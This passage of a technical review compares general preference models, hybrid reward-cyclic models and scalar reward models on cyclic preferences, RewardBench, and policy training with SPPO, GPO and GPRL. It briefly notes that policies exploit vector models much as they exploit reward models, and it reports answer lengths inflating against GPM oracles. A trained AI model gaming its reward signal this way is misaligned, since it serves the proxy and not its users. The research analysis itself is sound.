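| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A scalar model could not have done much better. Any ranking gets at least one of a cycle's three pairs wrong, so it can get at most two out of three right, or 66.7%. A random ranking is equally likely to get one or two pairs right, so it averages 50%. On three of the four datasets, the scalar model's accuracy was much closer to 66.7% than to 50%, although the paper's abstract likens it to random guessing.

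The result confirms that a GPM can store cycles in practice as well as in theory, but not that it would find them in ordinary data. Training ran for 50 passes over a few hundred examples, and the test used responses from the training set in different pairs. The labels also come from switching the criterion between comparisons, which real annotators may or may not do.

### Ordinary benchmarks

On RewardBench, the GPM trained from Gemma-2B averaged 82.3% with six numbers per response, while the scalar model averaged 74.9%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the GPM's lead shrank to 1.3 points (91.9% with eight numbers per response, against 90.6%), and the scalar model was slightly better on reasoning.

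RewardBench consists of separate pairs, and a single score can order any two answers correctly, so these gains can't come from GPM's ability to represent cyclic preferences. Its extra numbers must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model easier to train or by letting it represent several qualities at once.

Part of the gain may also have come from a weak baseline. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the comparison and added RewardBench 2, a harder test that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers. The table uses the two-number GPM throughout:

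| Benchmark and base model | Experiment | Scalar model | GPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 80.3 | +5.5 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.8 | 81.0 | +1.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.4 | +0.8 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.5 | 91.1 | +0.7 |
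| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 55.9 | 55.3 | −0.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 70.1 | 70.1 | 0.0 |

With Gemma-2B, GPM's score barely changed between the two experiments, while the scalar model's rose by five points. One possible reason is that the second experiment divided every model's scores by 0.1 during training. The loss Zhang and colleagues give for their scalar model in the test on cycles has no such divisor.

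### A separate score for overall quality

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that a GPM with only two numbers per response cannot represent three responses in a cycle along with a fourth that beats all three, though it can represent the cycle alone. The three responses would have to lie within the half-circle of points that the fourth beats, and three points within a half-circle cannot form a cycle. Four numbers per response are enough, because one circle can represent the cycle and the other can represent the fourth response's wins.

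The paper also claims that for any fixed vector size, there is some cycle of responses for which the model can't represent another response that beats them all. But the proof holds the vectors of the responses in the cycle fixed. A model that uses at least four numbers per response could give those responses different vectors, keep the scores between them exactly the same, and represent a winner as well. The limitation is therefore better understood as a possible difficulty in training than as a limit on what a larger GPM can represent.

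The paper's remedy is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary reward to the vector score:

s(y ≻ y') = r(y) − r(y') + (the GPM score of y over y')

HRC gives a response that is better than the rest a high reward r, which leaves its vectors free to describe cycles. In a test on UltraFeedback responses with one clear winner and a three-way cycle, both GPM and HRC first learned the winner's three pairs, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. They then learned the cycle, except for GPM with two-number vectors, which never did. HRC with two- or four-number vectors plus the reward learned faster than GPM with four-number vectors and ended more accurate.

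On RewardBench 2, HRC with two numbers plus the reward scored 57.6% with Gemma-2B and 71.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, 1.2 and 0.9 points above the best scalar model or GPM. Small design choices changed the score by about as much. With Llama-3.1-8B, removing the rule that vectors have length 1 lowered the score by 1.0 point in one version of HRC and raised it by 0.6 in another. The paper emphasises HRC's lead on questions with several equally correct answers, but with the larger model that lead is 74.5% to 73.5%, a difference of one item out of 102.

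HRC's two parts don't separate as cleanly as the additive part and the cyclic remainder do in theory. The vectors' score is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part also contained some overall quality.

### Policies trained against vector models

A policy can exploit a vector model much as it exploits a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with SPPO and with their own variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which uses average log-odds in place of win rates. GPT-4-turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. These are the figures for GPO after the third round:

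| Oracle | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, 2B | 44.2 | 42.2 | 2,151 |
| GPM, 2B | 48.3 | 37.7 | 2,582 |
| Scalar model, 8B | 38.6 | 40.4 | 1,969 |
| GPM, 8B | 41.5 | 39.0 | 3,249 |

GPM gave a higher raw win rate than the scalar model but a lower corrected one at both sizes, and the same was true with SPPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers. That is hard to reconcile with the 8B result, where answers grew from 1,959 tokens to 3,249 while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 to 7.54, below the untrained model. When they adjusted GPO for length and trained for one round, the 2B GPM and the 2B scalar model had almost the same corrected win rate (45.55 and 45.51).

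*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with HRC as the oracle, again for three rounds. It compared plain SPPO with a version that reweights the two parts of the score each round. In round t, the reward part gets a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the vector part gets 1 − 1/√t.

| Oracle and method | Corrected win rate, 2B oracle | Corrected win rate, 8B oracle |
|---|---|---|
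| Scalar model, SPPO | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3 | 41.1 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0 | 40.6 |
| HRC, changing weights | 44.8 | 41.9 |

The best policy in each column learned mostly from the reward part. In the first round the reward part has a weight of 2 and the vectors have a weight of 0, and by the third round the weights are still 1.58 and 0.42. Reversing the schedule, so that training began with the vectors alone, lowered the 8B result to 38.7. These results only weakly support the idea that cycles drive the gains, though equal weights gave a higher raw win rate than either schedule.

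*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. Its method, GPRL, builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses, scores them, and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. GPRL computes this separately for each of GPM's subspaces and adds the results, so that no single quality can dominate just because its scores are large. It also tracks how much of the variation among responses comes from each subspace. If these shares drift too far from their starting values, GPRL shifts weight to the neglected subspaces and strengthens the KL penalty.

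Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using an 8B GPM with three subspaces, GPRL reached a corrected win rate of 56.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9 for GRPO with a scalar model. GPRL's answers were also shorter (1,600 tokens against 1,893), and its MT-Bench score was higher (8.33 against 7.69). Umer and colleagues compared the two at the third epoch, after the scalar run had peaked, so the gap between the best versions of each would be smaller.

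Their tests with different numbers of subspaces help to separate cycles from capacity:

| Reward for the policy | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Scalar model | 41.9 (43.2 in the discussion of this test) |
| GPM, one subspace | 44.2 |
| GPM, two subspaces | 51.9 |
| GPM, three subspaces | 56.5 |
| GPM, six subspaces | 55.7 |

The version with one subspace can already represent a cycle, because the subspace is a circle, although Umer and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a scalar reward. Gaining the ability to represent cycles therefore adds one or two points, and the next twelve come from adding subspaces to a model that already had that ability. Some of those twelve may arise because the two-number model can't place a winner above a cycle, but it is more likely that most come from describing responses in more detail and balancing the parts. Scaling all the subspaces together instead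 of separately lowered performance by 4.2 points, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.7.

GPRL also handles cycles rather crudely. If a group contains A, B and C equally often, each response's wins and losses cancel, and the policy correctly stays unchanged. But a group of eight might contain three As, three Bs and two Cs. A then comes out slightly ahead and B slightly behind, only because the group has one fewer C, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into a full-sized update towards A.

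A better control would be a model trained on the same data that gives each response three ordinary scores, scales each score separately, and adds them. With fixed weights, such a sum can't produce cyclic preferences, so if GPRL still outperformed this model, that would be good evidence that the pairwise structure matters.

### When the cyclic part is small

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, approach the question from theory, by asking how far a pairwise method can end up from ordinary RLHF. Their method replaces one response with another, over and over. From a current response y, it moves to y' with probability proportional to

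μ(y') · exp(U(y', y))

where U(y', y) measures how strongly people prefer y' to y and μ is the reference policy. The moves favour responses that beat the current one. After enough of them, the probability of each response settles at a fixed value, and those values are the trained policy.

If U is a difference between two scores, the current response's score cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The next response then doesn't depend on the current one, and the method reaches the RLHF policy in one step. Using a scalar proxy's log-odds as U would therefore make the procedure pointless.

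When U is close to a difference of scores, the first step still gives nearly the same policy as RLHF would if each response's reward were its average U against the reference policy. The second step adds most of the correction for the remainder, the part of U that isn't a difference of scores. Koriyama and Liang prove that the Nash policy contains the same correction, so the two methods give nearly the same policy when the remainder is small.

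The earlier example in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, gives a sense of scale. Take the log-odds as U and suppose the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, average log-odds as the reward | 42.6% | 32.5% | 24.8% |
| Markov chain | 42.9% | 31.8% | 25.3% |

The remainder accounted for a ninth of the sum of squares but changed no response's probability by as much as one percentage point. A weaker KL penalty would magnify the difference, because dividing U by a smaller τ enlarges every part of it, including the remainder.

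Koriyama and Liang checked the approximation on 20 simulated responses whose preferences combined random scores with random pairwise effects. The chain and the Nash policy were nearly identical, and the predicted correction accounted for their distance from RLHF. The simulation did not use a language model. Applying the method to one would require a sampler that takes the current response as input and produces a better response.

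Such a sampler could also offer a new answer when a user rejects one, like Pásztor and colleagues' Follower. In the same three-way cycle, if each new answer were the one most people prefer to the previous one, a user would reach their favourite after two answers on average. With independent draws from the Nash policy, the average would be three.
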